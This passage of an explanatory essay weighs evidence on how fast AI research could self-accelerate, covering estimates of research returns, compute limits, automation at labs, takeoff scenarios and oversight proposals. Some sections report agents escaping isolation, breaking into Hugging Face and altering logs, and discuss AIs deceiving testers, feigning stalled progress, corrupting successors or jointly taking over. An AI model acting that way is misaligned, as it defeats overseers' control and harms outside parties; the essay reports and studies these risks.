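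Such an advance could have a large effect because the computers to run it would already exist. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least two million top researchers, if an expert-level AI cost about as much to run as today's models. They divide the 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) that OpenAI could generate each day by 5 million, a cautious estimate of the tokens needed for one researcher's daily work. By comparison, leading companies now employ thousands of human researchers.

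The first AI to do the whole job may be much more expensive to run, though. Forethought considers one that needs thousands of seconds to do the thinking an expert does in one second. Ten million copies of it would do only as much work as a few thousand experts. As the cost fell, the workforce would grow gradually instead of gaining millions of researchers at once.

Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, treat the initial speed-up when AI takes over all the research separately from *r*, which determines whether progress continues to accelerate. A company could get a sudden tenfold speed-up, which would be a discontinuity, and then slow down because *r* is below 1. If *r* is above 1, a company could start with a small speed-up and accelerate for years without a discontinuity.

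So far, AI seems to be taking over research quickly, but in stages. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. In the simple formula, this would raise the speed-up from 1.01 to 1.35. These speed-ups are only a rough illustration, because AI's work takes time and some of it may be less important than what people do. But the increase fits Christiano's prediction of a gradual crossing.

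### What is sudden at the FOOM point?

The FOOM point could come before AI can do all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a general condition for it. Progress sustains its own acceleration if a 1% improvement in AI software speeds up further improvement by more than 1%, without extra people or hardware.

To check this, we add up the effects of all the feedback loops. Suppose a 1% improvement speeds up research by 0.4% because new methods build on old ones, and by another 0.5% because AI does some of the work. The total is 0.9%, below the 1% threshold. If AI's contribution gradually rises from 0.5% to 0.7%, the total passes 1%, even though neither loop jumps or reaches 1% by itself.

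If people's work and computing power stay the same, the crossing has these effects:

| | At the FOOM point |
| --- | --- |
| AI's capability | Does not jump |
| Speed of progress | Does not jump |
| Change in percentage growth rate | Goes from falling slightly to rising slightly |
| Long-run result, if the loop stays strong | Changes completely |

By AI Impacts' definition, then, there is no discontinuity at the FOOM point, either in what AI can do or in how fast it improves. But there is a threshold, because a tiny difference in the strength of the feedback eventually has an enormous effect. The second step of the argument from degrees is therefore wrong if it is meant to rule out every kind of threshold, though the argument's conclusion that AI won't jump can still be right.

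The crossing would also be hard to notice when it happened. Companies keep hiring people and buying computers, so progress could accelerate long before AI could sustain the acceleration without these additions. The feedback could also weaken again, producing what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. This could happen if AI made one part of training much cheaper but couldn't improve the rest, which would then account for nearly all the cost.

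People could also turn a gradual transition to self-improving AI into a jump. When Fermi started the first nuclear reactor, he had the control rod pulled out a few inches at a time and waited to see whether the reaction levelled off. A company that saw its AI begin to improve itself might instead give it ten times as many computers the same day.

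## Is the feedback in AI research strong enough to run away?

The feedback may be strong enough to run away, but nobody has measured it well enough to tell. Most estimates put it slightly above the level at which AI progress would keep accelerating by itself, but their margins of error are wide, and most leave out the possibility that AI researchers would run short of computers for experiments. So far, AI is taking over AI research quickly but in stages.

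### Estimates of *r*

If AI did all the research, progress would keep speeding up as long as the returns to research effort, *r*, stayed above 1. To estimate *r*, economists divide the past growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if a field's software efficiency doubles every 8 months and its research effort doubles every 12 months, *r* is 1.5.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, did this for three fields of AI research and got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. Tadepalli compares some of their results with other published estimates, including one for chess programs by Ege Erdil and colleagues.

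| Field | Source | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Mostly the cost of running language models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Chess programs | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Only the range for language models, the most relevant field, is entirely above 1, but both halves of the calculation are doubtful. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field. This leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas helped, and if their numbers grew at a different rate, the estimate of *r* is wrong.

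The software half has a bigger problem, because AI companies were adding computers rapidly throughout the period and some software improvements work well only on a large scale. Tadepalli cites a study that retrained old AI designs with and without particular improvements. The study accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but without the improvements that depended on scale, the gain was only about 2.6-fold, or roughly 9% a year. Compared with recent growth in research staff, that rate would put *r* at about 0.1.

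An *r* of 0.1 is probably much too low, because a company that stopped buying computers would still have the ones it owned and could find methods that work well at that scale. But the true value with a fixed number of computers is probably lower than the table suggests. However, Chan and colleagues point out that most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use tools. Counting these would raise *r*.

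### How fast would progress accelerate?

Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of AI taking over all the research, if *r* stayed the same and nothing else slowed progress. For the two parts of *r*, they use the averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, which are 1.40 for λ (how much extra researchers help) and 1.01 for β (how quickly ideas get harder to find).

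1. With these values, each doubling of software quality makes growth 31% faster.
2. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, which is roughly today's pace, the next ones take 3.4, 2.6 and 2 months.
3. Growth is ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, which take about 17 months altogether.

At that point, five weeks would bring as much progress as a year does now. If we extend the calculation, software becomes infinitely good about two months later, so the calculation must stop being accurate around then, if not well before.

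The year and a half also depends on an unusually high λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the speed of progress. Most models assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. With the same *r*, reaching ten times the speed takes about 23 months if λ is 1 and almost four years if λ is 0.5. So even if we measured *r* perfectly, we would know whether progress would accelerate, but not how soon.

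### More tasks and cheaper work

An AI can get better at research by learning to do more of the tasks involved, or by doing the same tasks with less computing power. Tadepalli models these separately and finds that an intelligence explosion requires both kinds of improvement.

A furniture workshop might have machines that saw wood but can't varnish it. If the machines get faster at sawing, varnishing soon limits output. If they learn to varnish but get no faster, they have to divide the same working hours between two jobs. Output can keep accelerating only if the machines take over more of the jobs and also do them faster.

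In AI research, the tasks that only people can do put a ceiling on the total research effort:

ceiling = human effort × (1 / share of tasks only humans can do)<sup>1/(1−σ)</sup>

Here σ measures how well extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another, with 0 meaning not at all. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, which makes the exponent about 2.6, so halving the share of human-only tasks raises the ceiling about sixfold.

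His two returns work like *r*. They are how many times AI's efficiency and the ceiling each double when cumulative research effort doubles. Both must be above 1 for an explosion.

To measure efficiency gains, he combined four estimates of how quickly the computing power needed for a given result falls. They suggest that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while leading companies' research staff grows about 2.4-fold. The estimated return is therefore 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

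To estimate the ceiling, he needed to know how fast AI is taking over research tasks. No complete public list of those tasks exists, so he used METR's time horizons instead and assumed that an AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. He attributed 46% of the growth in horizons to better software and the rest to more computing power. The estimated return was 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

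The estimate of that second return relies on very little data. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli estimated that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. He based this figure on the tasks longer than four hours, and there were only 15 of them. If he had used every task longer than one hour, the figure would have been about 30%. METR also chose the tasks to test AI, so their lengths may not match those of real research tasks.

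To allow for these uncertainties, he ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the inputs.

| Which returns were above 1? | Share of simulations |
| --- | --- |
| Both, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| The ceiling only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. In his simulations, the outcome depended mostly on how quickly AI was becoming more efficient. Among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, none led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest gains.

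The model also leaves out two things that could change the answer in opposite directions. It doesn't include the need for computers to run experiments, which could prevent an explosion. And it treats an AI that is better than any human at choosing research directions as merely a cheaper worker, though such an AI might find ideas that no number of ordinary researchers would.

### Would the last tasks release a leap?

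We can use the ceiling to help judge whether research would suddenly speed up when AI took over the last human tasks. Suppose a company's computers can do 999 times as much research as its staff, roughly the ratio of two million AI researchers to two thousand people. Tadepalli's formulas then give the total research effort as a multiple of what the staff could do alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | If extra work can't make up for a shortage (σ = 0) | With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61 |
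| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | About 210 |
| 99% | 100 | About 960 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the right-hand column, almost all of the increase comes before AI can do 99% of the tasks, because by then the company's computers are already doing nearly as much useful research as they can. In the middle column, automating the last 1% multiplies research effort by ten.

Whether automating the last tasks would cause a sudden jump depends on σ, and Tadepalli notes that nobody has estimated σ for AI research. His value of 0.61 comes from a model of how AI would automate the whole economy.

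Even in the middle column, effort would jump only if a single new AI took over most of the remaining tasks. If each doubling of the time horizon removes 60% of the remaining human work, going from 99% to 99.9% automation takes about two and a half doublings. At the pace since 2023, that is about 11 months, enough time for several new models. But research would be much faster by then, so those doublings might take only weeks. If building a new AI still took months, a single model could then account for the whole increase.

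Knowing which tasks will be automated last would also help. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated how far current AI automates each, from 0 to 5. Repeating the ratings every few months would show whether the hardest tasks are automated one at a time or several at once.

### Could AI researchers run short of computers?

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so having a hundred times as many researchers would not make progress a hundred times faster if computing power stayed the same. The extra researchers could choose experiments more carefully and waste less computing power, which would help up to a point.

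In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out how this changes the conditions for an explosion once AI can replace human researchers, assuming the number of computers stays fixed.

| Can research labour replace computing power in experiments? | What an explosion requires |
| --- | --- |
| Yes, fairly easily | *r* above 1 |
| Partly (the borderline case) | A higher *r*, depending on how much of the research input is computing power |
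| Only with difficulty | Ideas that get easier to find as software improves |

In the borderline case, *r* would have to be above 3 if computing power made up two-thirds of the research input, which is higher than any central estimate in the earlier table. The last requirement is even harder to meet. Whitfill and Wu consider it fairly implausible, because if ideas got easier to find, human researchers could cause an explosion without AI.

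To find out which case applies, they examined four AI companies between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using far more computing power per researcher, then researchers and computing power can probably replace each other. They measured this with an elasticity, the percentage by which computing power per researcher rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. Labour can replace computing power fairly easily only if the elasticity is above 1.

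The first estimate was 2.58, which makes an explosion possible. Allowing for the growing size of leading models lowered the estimate to −0.10, which is effectively zero and suggests that computing power would hold AI researchers back.

The difference comes from the size of the experiments researchers need. Companies have much more computing power per person than they used to, but their best models have grown too, so a test close to full size uses far more of it. More efficient software doesn't remove the problem, because it reduces the computing power needed for experiments and leading models by the same proportion, and developers then use the freed computing power to build better models.

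Both estimates rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if this ratio has changed. In one of their checks, calculating computing prices differently lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold.

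The answer probably depends on how well small experiments predict results in large models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already make some useful predictions from very small models, and that AI might find better ways to do so. If it did, a company could test many more ideas on the same computers. But a method that looks good in a small model can fail in a large one.

People close to the work disagree about how much AI progress would speed up if researchers worked faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that overall progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it had observed, or about 40-fold if the observed gain was fourfold. If progress kept doubling with every fivefold or 40-fold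 increase in speed, researchers who worked a thousand times as fast would make progress about 20 times as fast by the first estimate, but less than four times as fast by the second.

### Limits from training time and data

Training a leading model takes three months or more, which could slow an explosion quite early. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the third doubling of software takes only 2.6 months, a pace a company couldn't keep if each improvement had to wait for a new model to finish training. At ten times today's speed, researchers would make two and a half years of progress during a three-month run, so the new model would be badly out of date when it was ready.

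Companies can avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of starting again. They can also immediately use any new software that runs the same model more cheaply. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how far such methods could go.

Data may also be a limit. Language models learn from text people have put on the internet, and the supply is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for an AI that is better than they are.

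In mathematics and programming, developers already get around a shortage of data by having a model attempt many problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. Much of AI research could work the same way, because an AI can change a training method, run it and see whether the result is better. This approach is harder in biology, where checking an idea may mean waiting weeks for cells to grow. So even if a shortage of data didn't stop an intelligence explosion, AI might become superhuman at AI research long before it was equally good at medicine.

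### How much AI research does AI do now?

AI does a large and growing share of AI research, but mostly under human direction. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) at OpenAI now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) acknowledges that the agents' performance is still uneven. Udinmwen reports that they succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

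Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The company's broader measure divides its research and development into 378 kinds of task and weights them by how much staff time they take. By this measure, the share of work that AI did with only high-level supervision reached 26% in August. Anthropic hasn't published the list of tasks or the individual ratings, so outsiders can't tell whether the remaining 74% is slightly harder work or a different kind of work.

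Some outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI caused about 80% of the recent doubling in the speed of progress. If the speed rose from 1 to 2, it would have reached only 1.2 without AI, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

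This is more than the 1.35 that the simple speed-up formula gives for 26% automation. One likely reason is that AI also helps people with work it can't do alone. According to Globaia's summary, METR found that most of the speed-up comes from assisting researchers, and that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training.

The estimate of a doubling may be too high. When METR included models from other companies, it estimated that progress had become only 1.4 times as fast. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible explanations from METR. Earlier tests may have underrated Anthropic's models, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make the comparison misleading.

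Researchers also report a speed-up, though their impressions are less reliable evidence. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected this to rise to 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

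### Can AI invent better training methods?

An intelligence explosion requires AI that can write code, monitor experiments and find new ideas for improving AI. The evidence that AI can do the last of these is much weaker than the evidence for the first two.

AI systems have had some early successes in AI research. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that discovered algorithms that cut language models' training time by 1%. Halving the training time would take about 70 such cuts. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems working alone have beaten human experts on one AI safety problem, and that in some situations AI predicts more accurately than experts which research ideas will work. In an early trial, an automated system came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference, though workshops can have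 lower standards than the main conference.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* is more sceptical, based on two case studies. Agents make progress when success is easy to check, but in much of AI research it isn't.

The two case studies and the few successes are both weak evidence. But if AI continues to struggle with open-ended work, people's judgment will be the last bottleneck, and σ will matter a great deal. AI might make up for poor judgment by testing thousands of ideas, but only if it has enough computers.

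### How near is the threshold?

The shortest forecasts come from extending current trends. Mowshowitz wrote in November 2026 that naively extrapolating METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement perhaps less than a year away, but added that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck. Chan and colleagues extend the trend in time horizons and find that by mid-2028, AI could complete research projects that take people several months. They also take seriously the possibility of full automation within the next few years.

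These extrapolations rely mostly on tasks whose results are easy to check. AI as Normal Technology objects that such tasks cover only a narrow part of AI research, and Chan and colleagues accept that AI's success on them doesn't always make people more productive at real work. If the rest of the research is much harder for AI, full automation could take considerably longer.

Fully automating AI research wouldn't guarantee an explosion, either. Progress could still slow down if *r* were below 1 or if there weren't enough computing power for experiments.

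Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says full recursive self-improvement has not happened and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

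So far, the feedback seems to be strengthening gradually. AI's share of the work at Anthropic has risen over many months, and progress there has perhaps doubled in speed. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

It is less clear how near the threshold is. Chan and colleagues judge that AI's contribution hasn't yet reached the level at which acceleration would sustain itself, but that newer systems are probably getting close. We can't tell from current growth, because companies are still adding people and computers.

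Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments are the best way to improve the evidence. A company could give similar research teams the same computers but very different amounts of AI labour, and compare how much each team improves a model. If ten times the labour produced hardly any extra progress, a software intelligence explosion would be unlikely even after AI could do all the research.

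## What changes if takeoff is continuous but fast?

If takeoff is continuous but fast, people will probably see dangerous abilities in a weak form before a strong one, because there will be intermediate systems. But they may have only months to respond, and the faster the takeoff, the less time they will have to study those systems before the next ones arrive.

AI has already made progress that was continuous but fast. The researcher Matthew Barnett gives the example of a family of image generators that produced crude black-and-white faces in 2014 and nearly photorealistic ones by late 2018. Each paper improved a little on the one before, so no project got far ahead of the others, yet the whole change took only four years.

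### A takeoff in three years

Davidson forecast in 2023 that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do a fifth of jobs to being able to do all of them. His central guess was that training an AI to do every job would take about 10,000 times as much computation as training one to do only a fifth, counting better software as extra computation. He expected the computation available for training, counted this way, to grow about tenfold a year at first. At that rate the gap would close in four years, and AI's growing help with research would shorten that.

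The step from human level to far beyond it could be even quicker, because a company that can train such an AI can also run a huge number of copies. A rough calculation shows why:

1. If 20,000 good researchers double the quality of AI software every two years, each doubling takes 40,000 years of one person's work.
2. By the time AI reaches human level, researchers will have used up the easy improvements. A doubling might then take 100 times as much work, or 4 million years.
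3. If the company runs 100 million copies, they do 4 million years of work in about two weeks.

This assumes that the copies never duplicate each other's work or wait for anything. Davidson's full model allows for both problems, and he estimated that going from human-level AI to superintelligence would take one to twelve months.

He seems to have moved his expected dates about a decade earlier since then. In 2023, his main scenario had AI doing much of AI research by around 2040. Three years later, he co-wrote a paper with Chan and 20 others that treats AI doing all of it within a few years as a serious possibility. A joint paper can't give his personal forecast, and this one doesn't repeat his estimate for the jobs. But it concentrates on the faster route to an explosion, through better software alone.

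### What can people learn from weaker systems?

Barnett describes two ways to deal with an AI that behaves well in tests but plans to turn on its developers later. Developers could try to guarantee that no AI ever does this, or they could catch and correct such AIs as they appear. If one system might suddenly become far more capable than all the others, developers need the guarantee. Catching failures is more realistic when each system is only slightly stronger than the last, because the AIs that monitor it will be nearly as capable as it is.

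Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar case in *Continuity Assumptions* (2022). An AI that tries to deceive people and does it badly should appear before one that does it well. Developers could test remedies on the weaker AI and show it to sceptics. Kulveit suggests testing for deception throughout training, so that developers can slow down or stop when the results start to change quickly.

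Chan and colleagues describe a recent failure that people could learn from. OpenAI ran about 1,200 AI agents on cybersecurity tests, with each agent supposedly isolated from the others. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also tried to alter the records of what they had done, but investigators reconstructed much of it.

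Tests of weaker systems can still be falsely reassuring. One reply to Kulveit points out that today's AI might be able to cause a catastrophe when yesterday's slightly weaker one could not. Tests of yesterday's AI would then show only how it behaves without that option. The same problem arises with the AI that behaves well until it can hide everything it does.

AIs could also be harmless individually but dangerous together. In a reply to Barnett, one reader imagines AIs with bad goals that mostly follow instructions because none of them could take over alone. In this scenario, each company profits from using more of them, and each addition raises the risk only slightly, but eventually there are enough of them to take over together.

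Kulveit accepts that continuity doesn't make AI safe. Even if every system did what its developers wanted, people could end up powerless and with little idea of what was happening around them.

### How many chances would people get?

The number of failures people can learn from depends on how fast AI capability grows. Suppose developers need four months to understand a failure, fix it and check that the fix works. Suppose also that capability doubles six times between the first AI that tries to deceive its testers, who easily catch it, and the first one they can't catch at all.

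| Capability doubles every | Time between the two AIs | Failures developers can fix, one after another |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 3 years | 9 |
| 3 months | 18 months | 4 |
| 1 month | 6 months | 1 |

Progress is equally continuous in every row, but in the last row developers are close to having only one try, as they would after a jump.

A reader challenged Kulveit with the more extreme case of an AI improving continuously from the level of a preschooler to superintelligence in 24 hours. Kulveit replied that developers with good enough oversight could still stop the training partway. That would work only if they noticed in time, and another reader suggested the AI might pretend to have stopped improving at about human level. The first reader actually expected the change to take a year or two, but thought competition would rule out a pause and the safety problems would be too hard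 to solve in that time.

AI could also help developers fix failures faster, so the speed of AI progress isn't the only thing that matters. Chan and colleagues point out that some defences are easier to speed up than others. Attackers and defenders of computer systems both work mostly with software, so AI could help them about equally. AI could also speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. A takeoff slow enough for computer security to keep up could therefore still be too fast for public health.

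Even a constant speed-up could be dangerous. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider a century of progress in a decade. They ask which problems people could leave to a trustworthy superintelligence, and which would arise, or become impossible to solve, before one was available.

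### Can each generation of AI check the next?

Developers hope to use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* gives the example of using GPT-5 to align GPT-6. It argues that this is more likely to work if takeoff is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, because an older model has a better chance of understanding a new one that is only slightly more capable. The plan also depends on safety research being much easier to check than to do, just as a finished sudoku is easier to check than to solve.

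That assumption may fail for AIs much more capable than the people in charge. Chan and colleagues write that reliable oversight by AI is an unsolved problem and that recent models have become harder to oversee. They also warn that an AI with bad goals could secretly corrupt the development of its successors.

A faster takeoff increases the risk of inherited flaws by fitting more generations of AI into the same period. Suppose each generation has a 1% chance of introducing a flaw that nobody ever finds and all later generations inherit. The chance of having such a flaw is about 10% after ten generations and about 40% after fifty. Fifty generations take half a century at one a year, but only a little over four years at one a month.

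### Can a small lead become decisive?

A company or country has a decisive advantage if its lead is so large that its rivals can't stop it from doing what it wants. A sudden jump could create such a lead, but fast, continuous progress could also turn an ordinary lead into a decisive one.

Suppose one company is always six months ahead of its nearest rival, so the rival's AI today is as good as the leader's was six months ago. At first, capability doubles every six months, so the leader's AI is twice as capable as the rival's. Then AI starts doing more of the research, and the leader's capability begins to double every month. The rival speeds up in the same way six months later.

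| Months since the leader sped up | Leader's advantage in doublings | Leader's capability compared with the rival's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 2 times |
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.6 times |
| 3 | 3.5 | 11 times |
| 6 | 6 | 64 times |

The leader is still six months ahead at the end, and its capability has never jumped, but a six-month lead now amounts to six doublings instead of one.

An AI that is 64 times as capable by some measure doesn't necessarily make the leader 64 times as powerful, since the leader has no more factories or soldiers than before. The leader also has no more time to be careful, because the rival catches up if the leader stops for six months to make its AI safe.

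The lead could disappear much sooner if someone stole the leader's AI. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a podcast interview, Christiano warned that AI companies' security isn't strong enough to prevent this. If a company delayed releasing a powerful AI for safety reasons, others might steal it or the methods for building it. He therefore thinks that slowing down during an intelligence explosion would have serious drawbacks, and that companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their systems.

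Barnett and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argue that a gradual takeoff could still produce a decisive advantage. Barnett's example is the rifle, which improved a little each decade but gave the countries that could manufacture it a great advantage over those that couldn't. Kokotajlo adds that a group can start with a modest advantage and use each success to gain more resources, as Hernán Cortés did when he conquered Mexico in two years.

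A country with a decisive lead might have many competing AI systems, with no single one in control. Its lead would be dangerous for other countries, but that's different from one AI taking over.

Chan and colleagues warn that if a country seemed likely to turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, its rivals might threaten or attack it before it did. This would be less likely if AI technology spread, or if AI helped defenders more than attackers.

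### Would the economy give a warning?

Kokotajlo doubts that economic growth would give much warning, even in a gradual takeoff. He is most concerned about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. That point could come before world output starts to grow unusually fast, so Christiano's output-doubling test could miss it.

An AI that cost $10,000 an hour to run would be too expensive to replace most workers, but a government or political party could easily afford it. New products also take years to spread through the economy, while an AI with bad goals might need much less time to persuade the people in charge that its safeguards were good enough.

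Kokotajlo supports this with the history of European empires. By 1700, European countries directly ruled most of the Americas, yet world output didn't grow much faster until the Industrial Revolution. But someone pointed out in reply that growth in the leading countries had already sped up. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500 and 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700. Kokotajlo accepted that this weakened his example, though he still thought output was a poor guide.

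He proposes judging a takeoff by conditions that affect safety more directly, such as whether small AI failures come before catastrophic ones, how alarmed people are, and whether many projects or only a few are close to the frontier. A takeoff could do well on all of these and still fail the output test, or the other way round.

### Does speed change the outcome?

Yudkowsky and Soares think speed won't change the outcome. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they write that their argument that AI would cause human extinction requires only that AI keeps improving until it surpasses people. Speed matters to them because it changes how soon people must act. If bacteria in a dish double every hour, they take a day or two to become visible and then only hours to cover the dish, so anyone who waits to see them has lost most of the time available to act.

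Others think a slower takeoff could change the outcome. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, because researchers can study very powerful systems and governments can respond to real problems. If so, it might be worth reaching takeoff sooner to make it last longer. One reply is that companies can't choose a slow takeoff, since its speed depends mostly on the technology.

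The two sides differ mainly over whether people would use extra time well enough to make AI safe. Gradual progress doesn't imply plenty of time. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) calls Christiano a longstanding believer in a relatively gradual takeoff, but he now warns of a catastrophe within a few years.

Christiano opened a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he meant that AIs would be in charge, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He told Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and that without a slowdown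 there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence in that time.

None of this requires a sudden jump. But if superintelligence arrived within a year and transformed the economy soon afterwards, the takeoff might fail Christiano's output-doubling test for a slow takeoff. He allowed for that possibility in his 2018 forecast.

Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). They agreed that even a 20% chance is high enough to need a serious plan.

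### How could people detect acceleration early?

AI companies use their best systems internally before anyone else sees them, so research could speed up a lot without outsiders noticing. Two of the most detailed proposals for preventing this come from Ord and from Chan and colleagues.

| What companies would report | Who suggests it | What it could reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generation times, especially for the main training and for later training with rewards | Ord | How quickly the feedback loop is turning |
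| Share of research contributions that come from AI | Chan and colleagues | How much of the research AI has taken over |
| Improvements in software efficiency | Chan and colleagues | Whether progress is speeding up |
| Spending on people, experiments and AI labour | Chan and colleagues | Whether a shortage of computers would slow an explosion |
| Incidents involving AI used inside the company | Chan and colleagues | Whether people are losing control |

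If two companies have the same capability doubling time, the one with the longer generation time could have much more room to accelerate. Suppose one company builds a new AI every twelve months, each eight times as capable as the last, and another builds one every four months, each twice as capable. Both companies' capability doubles every four months on average. If automation cut both cycles to two months without changing the gain from each new AI, the first company's AI would improve eightfold every two months and the second's only twofold.

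Even these reports won't settle whether an explosion has begun, partly because existing measures of AI ability are, as Ord notes, too rough to show which side of a threshold AI is on. He suggests also tracking whether the returns to each round of improvement are rising or falling.

Chan and colleagues say that current reporting rules either don't properly cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what to measure. Companies publish some figures voluntarily, but unevenly. Governments could require outside testing before a company uses a new AI for its own research, or place auditors inside the company, much as the US nuclear regulator places inspectors at power stations.

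Frequent reports on a company's AI would be essential in a fast takeoff. If capability doubles every six months, the AI may be about 1.4 times as capable as the one described in a three-month-old report. If capability doubles every month, it may be eight times as capable.

Governments would also need to decide in advance how they would respond to a worrying report, because normal lawmaking would be too slow. Both proposals include limits on how much capability may rise in a given period. Chan and colleagues also suggest preparing ways to pause particular research projects in data centres. They warn that a government could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except one it favoured.
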